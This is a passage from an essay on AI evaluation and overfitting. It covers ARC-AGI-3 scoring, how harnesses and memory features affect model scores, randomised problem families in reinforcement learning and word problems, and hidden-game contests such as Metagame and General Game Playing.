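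Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 as a demonstration and withheld another 110, whose mechanics overlap little with the public ones. As with ARC-AGI-2, the withheld games form a Semi-Private set for testing commercial models and a private set for the Kaggle contest. Each of these two sets has 55 games.

The score depends on how many moves a system needs. For each level that it completes, the score is

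min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is a human baseline, roughly the middle figure among the people who completed the level. If the human figure is 10 and the system takes 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights run from 1 to 5, so a system that completes the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it completed those levels at half the human pace, it would score 10%.

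The forum user momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, complains that squaring punishes below-human play for no good reason and makes the score informative only near human level. This criticism is fair for the middle of the scale, but it doesn't explain the very low scores at launch, when the best system, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%. Official runs stop when a system has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. A total of 0.50% therefore means that Opus 4.6 left most levels unfinished rather than finishing them slowly.

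Only moves in the game count as actions, so a harness can have the model reason, run code and call tools for any length of time between moves.

### A harness built on three games

Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with only three of the public games to work from, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, lets the model write Python code to search its record of earlier frames and moves for what it needs. That record soon outgrows what a model can take in at once, because a single frame has 4,096 cells.

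In a variant of a game called TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

The model was the same each time, so the harness must account for the difference in TR87. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model had no trouble perceiving the frames, since it could play TR87 very well once it had a suitable way of working. This seems right. The paper also concludes that a harness's performance on games its makers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. It reports a sharp split between the two groups, but its two examples illustrate this poorly. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the Duke team worked from, yet the harness carried over to TR87 and not to BP35.

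That matters for deciding whose skill the 97.1% measures. The Duke team can't have solved TR87 for the model, because they didn't know what was in it. But they knew what sort of game to expect and had worked out that a player would need to look things up in its own history. By Chollet's verbal definition, the success counts as developer-aware generalisation by the harness and the model together, since Opus 4.6 had made no progress on its own.

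### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize wanted to keep two kinds of preparation off its official leaderboard. It calls one "task-specific overfitting", in which someone who knows the public games builds a system and then tests it on those games. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves people had made, much as Chollet's table returns stored answers.

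"Domain-specific overfitting" is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer might train a model on thousands of lookalike games, or write a harness with strategies that suit the format. Suppose a developer used the harness to tell the model that the first level is a tutorial and that later levels combine its rules. That advice would help with every game in the benchmark, including the hidden ones, without revealing anything specific to one game. It would be useless for almost anything else.

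In the number-series test, storing the answer to one series would be a task-specific solution, and writing the constant-difference rule would be a domain-specific one. Testing on new constant-difference series would reveal the stored answer but not the rule, because the rule would solve those series too.

In addition to using hidden games, ARC Prize therefore ruled at launch that official scores would use no harness, arguing that future general systems "will not need task-specific external handholding to approach new tasks". It used the same short prompt to tell every model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. Developers could post harness results on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify.

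People can disagree about whether a harness is domain-specific even when anyone can read it. The company Symbolica built one in which a coordinating agent never touches the game but sends out subagents, which play and report back in short summaries. It solved all three games that ARC Prize had released early. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion thread about the result, the forum user lairv relayed the makers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied there that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. Both sides may have had a point, since the subagents might well be useful for other work and the prompts not at all. They could at least argue from the text of the harness, which nobody outside Google could do with Gemini 3's training data.

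momom2 objects to the rule itself, comparing it to a ban on chain-of-thought (step-by-step reasoning in words) in the original ARC puzzles. The comparison is apt, because *ARC-AGI-3* recalls that chain-of-thought began as an outside harness around GPT-3 and only later became part of OpenAI's models. ARC Prize expected the best harness ideas of 2026 to go the same way, and it was willing to count them once they sat behind a company's general-purpose interface. Within four months it had to decide whether one such idea had arrived.

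### OpenAI's two settings

At first the models barely improved. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, lists GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18%. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI still found this score puzzling, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the lower scores to the official software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit allows about 40 frames, while some levels take a person 50 moves.

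OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation, and "compaction" replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

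The score roughly tripled from 13.3% to 38.3%, not from the official 7.8%, which was measured on the Semi-Private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, even though the Opus 5 figure is an official score and the two models played different games with different software.

In a reply added to the same article, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He considered general-purpose settings fair if a company offered them to every customer and hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but could accept that as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

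This was a sensible place to draw the line, and it departs from the wording of the launch rule, which treated even the choice of tools as a possible source of inflated scores. Chollet's version depends on where a feature came from and whether it contains anything about the games.

### The same model with two harnesses

ARC Prize put the change into practice in September, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two ways. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which keep the model's reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the Semi-Private games:

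| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

People usually quote the best score under each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort levels. When effort is equal, the gap between the harnesses is about 36 points at maximum effort, 45 at high and 60 at medium, so the harness mattered more when the model reasoned less. The better result also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

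Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. She takes this to show that the harness contributed more to the score than the reasoning did. But the result is odd if the adapter mainly helps by retaining reasoning, because a model that does no private reasoning presumably has none to retain. Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies, or it may have become so good at such games that it hardly needed to deliberate.

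Constantin also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely on launch day. Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement.

By December several companies had models near the top of the scale. Faisal reports all the scores below except Claude Fable 5.2's second figure, which comes from ARC Prize's table of results. That table doesn't list the harness, but the score is so far above the Standard one that the model presumably used the Provider Adapter.

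| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (presumably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. With the companies' own memory features, Astra leads and all three models are within three points of each other, so which company appears to have the best model depends on the setup used.

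ARC Prize now describes both harnesses in its testing policy, says that they "answer different evaluation questions", and promises to report them separately and label each result. However, the results table gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so a reader comparing GPT-6.2's 100% with GPT-5.6's 7.78% in that column would not learn that the harness changed as well as the model.

### Is memory part of the system?

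OpenAI treats memory as an ordinary part of the system. It trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and its customers use them that way. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. If the harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move, the score partly measures how well the model works without it.

In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested how forgetting affects a model in an artificial task. The model saw a fact early on and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, GPT-6 Luna succeeded every time. It also succeeded in all 200 episodes when the harness dropped old material but let it look the fact up again. When the harness dropped old material and the model couldn't look the fact up, its success rate fell to 7.5%, about what guessing would give.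 A player of ARC-AGI-3 is often in this last situation, because it has to work out for itself what a key does or what a level requires and can't look this up.

The other view is that memory features are outside help. Companies design their own and don't disclose how they work, so a weaker model with better software may score higher. A minimal harness gives every model the same conditions. It also leaves the model to decide what to write down, and doing this well is arguably a skill in itself. A model can do quite well with only its own notes, as Fable 5.2 did when it scored 81.2%.

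But the Standard harness doesn't leave everything to the model either. According to Lencevicius, its prompt now includes a sentence that invites the model to put anything it wants to carry forward into its reply. He measured what that sentence and the other components contribute by changing them one at a time, with Gemini 3.8 Flash playing four public games:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Mean score |
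|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and an invitation to take notes recovered 86% of the gap between the two official harnesses, without any of the company's hidden reasoning. Removing the one-sentence invitation led to a 27-point drop.

The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because Lencevicius counted only one run for each combination of game and harness, and he had picked games in which the gap was already known to be large. In one game, two runs of the same configuration scored 58 and 18. If he had replaced one disputed run with an earlier one, the third mean would have been 49.7 and the estimated gain from the invitation would have been only 13 points. The experiment provides stronger evidence that summaries help than it does for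 the size of any other effect.

Inviting a model to take notes, or letting it write its own summary, gives it no outside information about the games, but telling it to check the differences between the numbers in a series gives it the solution. OpenAI therefore seems to have the better case about whose skill the score measures, because the memory features let the model use what it found out for itself during the game. ARC Prize's objection about equal conditions is still a good reason not to rank companies by the Provider Adapter column.

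Neither harness controls for what the model learned before the test. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the Semi-Private games with similar features. Because both models had these features, they can't explain most of the rise, even allowing for the different games. Astra may be much better at exploring and planning. The public games had been available for five months, so it may also have trained on lookalikes, which a rule about harnesses can't detect.

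### Near-perfect scores on the public games

Other developers went further than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness that makes a model play "like physicists". The model has to:

1. decide which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter;
2. write a program that predicts what each move will do;
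3. check the program against everything that has happened so far, and revise it where it was wrong;
4. plan its moves inside the program before making them in the game.

Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues report both figures themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified them. NVIDIA says its AVO system took Claude Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100%.

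These figures can't be compared directly with official scores. Schema's figures come from the 25 public games. NVIDIA's almost certainly do too, because ARC Prize withholds the other games, but its 30% baseline matches Opus 5's official score on the Semi-Private games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison for its own harness and concludes that a great deal of intelligence is "left on the table" without one. Measuring how much AVO or the Strands harness added would require Opus 5's own score on the public games.

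There is also no simple way to adjust for the difference. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the Semi-Private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's official results, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, fit the paper's description. The larger problem is that anyone can study the public games before writing a harness.

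On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings and 95.35% with Schema. Part of the last increase comes from a favourable rule. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again at a higher setting and kept the better result. Lencevicius found that two identical runs can differ by 40 points, so a second try can help, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 57-point increase.

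Schema's makers had worked out how to approach an unfamiliar game, even if they hadn't solved any particular game for the model. Evans did something similar for ANALOGY when he decided what a rule should look like and left the program to find it. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models made of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand for planning, without instructions in the harness to do so. This strategy is much the same as Schema's, but it came from the model, or from whatever the model had trained on, rather than from a person.

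*Continual-ARC* (2026) comes closer to measuring such help. The model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 25.8% of ARC-AGI-3 levels on its own and 65.8% with a general harness. Wiping the harness's stored memory made no difference, so the researchers attribute the gain to the harness's way of playing. In a small pilot, one version of the harness included expert guidance on writing a model of the game, checking it and planning with it. That version solved the most levels and spent the least.

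If the model writes the harness, it deserves more of the credit for the score. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a harness whose memory, skills and tools changed automatically as it played the public games, and reports clear benefits. Improvements that a system makes during the test are more its own work than Schema's four steps are, though a person still designed the process that produced them.

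The Kaggle contest tested prepared systems on games their developers hadn't seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Lencevicius notes that entrants had to run openly available models offline. Tufa Labs had earlier published a harness that keeps a running note of the game's world, its goal, the effects of each action and any open questions. Several other prize-winners built on this harness. The note's design clearly came from thinking about ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't contain the solution to any particular game. Because the games were hidden, replayed solutions can't explain the 72.56%, but the score still reflects the developers' understanding of the format.

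## Generalised problem families

A developer who knows exactly which problem a system will be tested on can build the solution into the system's rules, weights or harness. One remedy is for the evaluator to define a problem family, a set of related tasks made by varying the parameters of one design, and draw new tasks from it after the system is finished.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues developed this remedy in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011) for agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated environment. They had already complained, in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, that many results in the field came from very few environments, and often from whichever settings had worked best after ad hoc tuning.

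In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in the field, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Researchers already know the best strategy, and an agent with that strategy written into it will outscore any agent that has to learn. Whiteson and colleagues call this "environment overfitting", meaning that the developer has tailored the learning algorithm so closely to the test environment that it does badly in others it was meant for. More data from the same environment can't expose the problem. Unlimited access to a simulator makes it worse, because developers can try as many settings as they like before the test. Whiteson and colleagues think the resulting bias is usually unintentional.

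### Scoring over a distribution

They define a generalised environment as a pair, G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩. Θ is a set of environments, and each member θ is one complete environment. The probability distribution μ gives the chance of drawing each θ. If S(x, θ) is the average score of agent x in environment θ, its score for the whole family is

J(x) = E[S(x, θ)], with θ drawn from μ

The evaluator can seldom run every environment, so in practice they draw n fresh ones and take the mean:

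J(x) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ S(x, θᵢ)

The 10,000 arithmetic progressions used earlier to test a table of stored answers are such a family. There θ is a pair, the first term and the step, so (2, 3) gives 2, 5, 8, 11. All pairs are equally likely under μ.

In a helicopter task from the field's competitions, θ includes the wind. The agent must hover near a fixed point and adapt while flying, because the wind differs from trial to trial. A developer can prepare the agent for wind in general but can't tell it which wind it will face.

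Whiteson and colleagues call an agent "fit" to a problem family G, rather than overfit, if it does well throughout G and badly elsewhere. Whoever chooses G therefore declares how much generality they want.

Averaging scores can mislead if environments use different scales. Suppose agent x scores 1,000, 3 and 3 in three environments, and agent y scores 1,010, 1 and 1. Agent y has the higher mean, but x scores higher in two of the three environments. Whiteson and colleagues suggest estimating how often one agent beats the other in the same environment, which doesn't require a common scale.

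### Open and secret versions

In the open version of the method, developers know G and can draw as many practice environments from it as they like. The evaluator then tests the finished agent on new draws. In the secret version, developers receive only a fixed set of practice environments, and a trusted third party keeps G hidden.

Keeping G secret guards against what Whiteson and colleagues call "uncertainty overfitting". The evaluator may know little about the winds a real helicopter will face, so G is only a guess at them. A developer who knows G can build an agent that performs well under that guess but fails in the real conditions. But G is hard to keep secret for years, so Whiteson and colleagues recommend the secret version for competitions and the open one for comparing agents over time.

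They also describe a way to avoid the choice. The evaluator draws a family at random, draws several environments from it, and then repeats this with other families. An agent can learn about the current family as it moves from one environment to the next. However, this could require a prohibitive number of trials.

### An agent that finds its own range

Whiteson and colleagues compared three kinds of agent to show that the method can reveal something a single environment can't. All three divided each measurement, such as the car's position, into cells and learned from experience in each cell. An agent has a limited number of cells, so if its developer sets the range too wide, the cells become too coarse to be useful.

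The adaptive agent started without a range and stretched its cells whenever it saw a value outside them. The baseline agent used one range wide enough for every environment in the experiment. The third agent, which the researchers called the "cheater", received the correct range each time.

The researchers made three problem families from Mountain Car and two other standard problems by adding random disturbances, rescaling and distorting the measurements, and varying the starting position. For each kind of agent, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 environments, then tested the best one on 100 new environments. The adaptive agent beat the baseline in all three families and roughly matched the cheater.

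In a single fixed environment, the adaptive agent would have had no such advantage, because any developer could have looked up the range and typed it in. Whiteson and colleagues call their set-up artificial and say they designed it to favour the adaptive agent. Because environments were drawn at random, the agent's designers could not build in the particular ranges, and the agent had to find each one itself. But the designers knew that ranges would vary and had worked out how to deal with it, so the score still partly reflects their knowledge of the family.

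### CoinRun

A problem family also lets researchers measure how much practice a system needs before it can handle new cases. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) did this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game they wrote for the purpose. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. A program can generate billions of levels, each from a number called a seed.

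They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level every time and met about two million. Every agent had the same total amount of play. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for two designs of neural network:

| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
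|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed on a third of new ones. A test on the training levels, then customary in the field, would have missed this failure. It would also have ranked the agents wrongly, because the smaller network scored highest on its training levels when it generalised worst. In a second game, where the agent had to navigate random mazes, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels closed only at about 128,000 training levels.

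CoinRun shows how much an agent memorised, but not how much its developers contributed. The researchers knew that a player needs to know the character's speed, so they painted two squares in the corner of each image to show it. When they supplied the speed in other ways, the agents generalised less well. Because the squares also helped on unseen levels, the gap between training and test scores doesn't show their effect.

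The same group later published Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) covers a competition that used Procgen, and describes the contest as the first to isolate generalisation across a broad set of such tasks. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the usual procedure as training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on the full range. The limit of 200 is a convention, and anyone with the generator can make more levels.

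### Word problems from templates

Language-model researchers build problem families by turning existing questions into templates. One template describes a cook who peels and then sautés some food. With one set of values, she can peel 6 shrimps a minute and sauté 30 in 10 minutes, and has 90 to prepare. Peeling takes 90/6 = 15 minutes and sautéing takes 90/30 × 10 = 30 minutes, so the whole job takes 45 minutes. Changing the names, foods and numbers gives a new question with the same solution method.

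In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. If a model had memorised the originals, it should do worse on the variants. Most of the 25 models did, by very different amounts. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% on the originals to 41.4% on the variants, OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, and GPT-4o only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as support for their hypothesis that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and couldn't reason logically.

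That conclusion was too strong for the evidence. The researchers tested whether the variant scores differed from the original score, which they treated as exact. But a score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of about four points if the questions are a random sample. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

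Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after the researchers corrected for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. There were just two models for which patterns learned in training were the only explanation they could find. With only 100 original questions, they could still have missed a real drop, and they tested no leading commercial model. Even so, their result is a warning that in any problem family, a lower score may have nothing to do with memorisation if the variants are harder than the original problem.

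Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on questions with an irrelevant remark added. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Two of the models subtracted five. GPT-4o's score had fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point when the names and numbers changed, but it scored 63.1% on questions with irrelevant remarks. So a model whose score barely changed within a problem family could still do much worse on questions just outside it. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

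An average over random variants can also hide failures within the family. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches each template for the variants that are hardest for a model. The search changes one name or number at a time, measures how much the model's response differs from its responses to variants it got right, and keeps the variants that differ most for the next round. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the variants explored this way than on the original questions, and 2.2% lower on the same number of random variants. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped by only 2.3% under the search.

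The larger drop is consistent with the smaller one because J(x) is an average, and a model can have a high average while failing badly in a few small regions of Θ. Those regions matter to anyone who needs a dependable system, but the search is designed to find failures, so its result is a poor estimate of how often they would occur in ordinary use.

### The engineer's program again

The engineer's two-rule program continues any progression, even when the first term and step are random. S(x, θ) is therefore 100% for every θ in Θ, and J(x) is 100% for any μ. Testing on a million series instead of a thousand only makes the estimate of J(x) more precise.

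Whiteson and colleagues argue that no amount of tuning can remove the uncertainty that G represents. They are right that tuning can't settle which θ the system will face, but the engineer doesn't need to know θ in advance, because the program can work it out from the series. For an arithmetic progression, that takes one subtraction. Finding the wind while flying a helicopter is harder, and a family in which θ is hard to discover leaves more for the system to do. But if the developer has supplied a method for discovering θ, the system only has to carry out that method.

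As long as the engineer knows which kinds of series Θ contains and can solve them, each new kind, such as Fibonacci series, requires the publisher to write one template and the engineer to write a few lines of code. Hiding the family helps only if the practice items don't reveal all the kinds it contains.

### When the generator is public

Chollet objects to published generators because a developer may work out the program behind the tasks and so solve them all at once, as the engineer did, or may use the generator to produce as much training data as they like. He names CoinRun as an example and says its test levels are only new samples from a distribution the developers already know.

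CoinRun's results support the second point. With unlimited training levels, the larger network solved 98.3% of unseen levels, and the gap between old and new levels disappeared. The extra practice gave this agent real skill, since it can play CoinRun reliably and the one trained on 100 levels couldn't. It might still be helpless in a game with different rules.

Mondorf and colleagues saw a similar effect with word problems. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on variants from some of the GSM-Symbolic templates, with worked solutions, and tested it on the remaining templates. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to as much as 83.0%, and the hardest training variants produced the largest gain. Holding back some templates therefore doesn't cancel the benefit of training on the others. Mirzadeh and colleagues found a limit to this benefit. A model they trained on questions with one extra clause improved slightly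 on other questions of that length but got worse on questions with two extra clauses.

The objection applies most directly to Reasoning Gym, a public library of more than 100 task generators in algebra, logic, graph theory, games and other fields. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents the same generators for training and evaluating models. Each generator comes with an answer-checking program and settings for difficulty, structure and presentation. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues say that an endless supply of new items removes the worry about memorisation, which is true for particular items, but a model can still learn the method for each generator, and the library exists partly to help it do so.

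What such training buys is an empirical question, and Stojanovski and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They trained it on several tasks from one field and then tested it on another task from the same field:

| Field | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
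| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Each test had only 50 problems, so the smallest gains could easily be chance. The reward on the training tasks rose sharply, but it included points for correct formatting, so it is hard to compare with these accuracy figures. A direct test of Chollet's objection would compare accuracy on new problems from the generators used in training with accuracy on problems from generators the model had never seen.

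Training sometimes helped in other fields too. After practice on algorithms, the model's score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. This counts against the strongest form of the objection, that practice with a generator improves skill only at that generator. Part of the gain may come simply from learning to finish an answer in the format the checker requires, though that would still have some value.

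The benefits were uneven, however. On the library's ARC-style puzzles, scores fell slightly, from 6.5% to 4.2% after algebra training and to 4.3% after game training. Mathematical training raised the same model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points but a Llama model's by only 1.1. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, which is within the margin of error.

Chollet seems right that a public generator can't test a model's ability if the developer may have trained the model on it. He was less right to suggest that such training needn't generalise at all, at least for these models. Anyone comparing two models on Reasoning Gym needs to know whether either was trained on it. That question gets harder to avoid each year. *TRON* (2026) lists Reasoning Gym among several libraries that developers can use for large-scale training, and adds 520 generators of its own for problems with images.

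### What a family measures

Chollet calls success on new cases from a known distribution "robustness", and for many purposes it is what a user needs. A company that flies one type of helicopter, for example, wants to know whether the autopilot can handle winds it hasn't flown in before. The company would learn far more about this from a test in 100 randomly drawn winds than from a test in one fixed wind.

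An evaluator can make the test more demanding by drawing the practice tasks from one part of Θ and the test tasks from another. Cobbe and colleagues report that Packer and others did this with six classic environments to see whether agents could cope with parameter values outside their training range. In a number-series test, the test items could have far larger terms than the practice items, but the engineer's program would still pass.

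Difficulty settings allow a similar check. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched from easy to hard settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by about 72 points on code tasks and 34 on graph problems. They suspect that models were applying solution templates instead of robust strategies. The drop is consistent with that, but longer problems also create more chances for error, and people would presumably do worse on them too. Testing people at both settings would help separate the two explanations.

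μ gives zero probability to every task outside the family, however widely the evaluator spreads the draws. A helicopter with unfamiliar controls, or a series built on a rule that isn't in Θ, contributes nothing to J(x), so a system can score 100% and still fail completely on either.

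## Tasks and generators kept from the developer

An engineer who knows every kind of series in a problem family can write a rule for each, however many new items the publisher draws. A stronger remedy is to keep the kind of task secret as well, so that developers learn what their system has to do only after they have built it. Researchers have mostly tried this with games, because they can change the rules completely and still measure success by who wins.

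### Metagame

In *METAGAME* (1992), Barney Pell complained that people were doing the interesting part of computer game-playing. A program that wins most of its games may show only that its programmer understood the game. Pell imagined a researcher who will soon receive the rules of an unfamiliar game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and earns money each time the program beats a skilled player. He asked what advice experts on game-playing programs could give this researcher.

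They could say "if it's chess, use the best chess program", but that helps with only one game. They could recommend searching many moves ahead, which helps with more games, but the researcher would still have to work out how to score a position. Pell thought learning programs hardly helped, because most learned from good players, so the advice would have to begin "first, find a human expert". Two programs that learn only from each other are unlikely to discover, for example, that a passed pawn is valuable in chess, because turning the pawn into a queen takes many careful moves, and neither program will make them unless it already has that goal.

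In Pell's proposed contest, Metagame, programs receive the rules of new games and must play them without help from their developers. He suggested giving the programs 24 hours to analyse the rules. *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (Pell, 1992) describes the computer program that generates the games. A grammar lists the options for each part of a game, such as the board, pieces and goals, and a table gives each option a probability. For example, the generator makes a piece move by a single leap with probability 0.4, a ride along a line of empty squares (like a rook's move) with probability 0.4, or a hop over other pieces with probability 0.2. Both players get the same rules, which makes a lopsided game less likely. The grammar can produce checkers and most of chess, as well as a vast number of games that nobody has played.

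One of these was turncoat-chess. Each player has a slug, two termites and two fireflies on a five-by-five board, and wins by starting a turn with no legal move. Pieces can capture their own side, and termites and fireflies switch sides when they reach the far end. Metagame leaves strategic analysis to the program, but Pell tried it himself on this game. After 20 minutes with the rules, he had a plan to capture the rest of his own pieces with a firefly, then move it to the far end. He also saw that an opponent could defeat the plan by handing him several slugs, which barely move and are hard to get rid of.

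Pell's thesis, *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (1993), describes METAGAMER, a program that reads a game's rules and derives a formula for scoring positions, including a value for each piece. On known games its values resembled those that experts use, and it played new games competitively on its first attempt. Pell supplied only a method for deriving such values, which Deep Blue's developers had to set by hand. But he had also written the game generator, so he knew better than anyone which general considerations would matter in its games. A test on somebody else's generator would have been more convincing.

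Pell deliberately made his generator public because he worried that developers would be aiming at a moving target if human designers invented the games. Metagame therefore hides only the individual games, while later contests hid more. Metagame relies on the class being too large for researchers to analyse every possible game and build in the results.

### General Game Playing

In 2005, Pell and other researchers revived the idea with an annual competition, which Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) review in *The International General Game Playing Competition*. This time people choose the games, and entrants don't know them beforehand. When a match begins, each program receives the rules as a set of logical statements that specify the starting position, the legal moves, what each move changes, when the game ends and who has won. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines and chess several hundred.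 The statements don't name the game, and many games are variants that no specialist program could play anyway, such as checkers on a cylinder.

The rule language can describe any finite game with complete information, so it covers far more games than Pell's grammar. *Metagame and General Game Playing*, a page on a personal website about machine learning in games, calls Pell's class of games ad hoc and says that General Game Playing answers this objection.

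The first winning programs relied on general hints about games, for example that it is good to have many legal moves. Cluneplayer, which won in 2005, used the time before each match to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each hint. This went wrong in the last game of the 2006 competition, a version of checkers with forced moves. The practice games had led Cluneplayer to favor restricting its opponent's choices, and the best way it found to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces.

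The biggest improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out many games from the current position with partly random moves, records which first moves tend to lead to good results, and spends more of its time on those. It doesn't need a formula for scoring positions, so nobody has to understand the game first. CadiaPlayer won with it in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 Genesereth and Björnsson reported that almost every general game-playing program used some version of it. By then, the winning programs had lost the first exhibition match against a human but won all the others.

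This largely answers Pell's complaint, since no person had analysed the games for CadiaPlayer. But *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) objects that agents in such contests "are not general in any sense", because they almost always have a perfect model of the game and rely heavily on it. A program that has the rules can work out what a move would lead to without making it, and Monte Carlo tree search depends on this. The organisers rather than the developers supply this help, and every entrant gets it, so it doesn't make the contest unfair. However, a win shows only that a program can play unfamiliar games when it can simulate the consequences of its moves.

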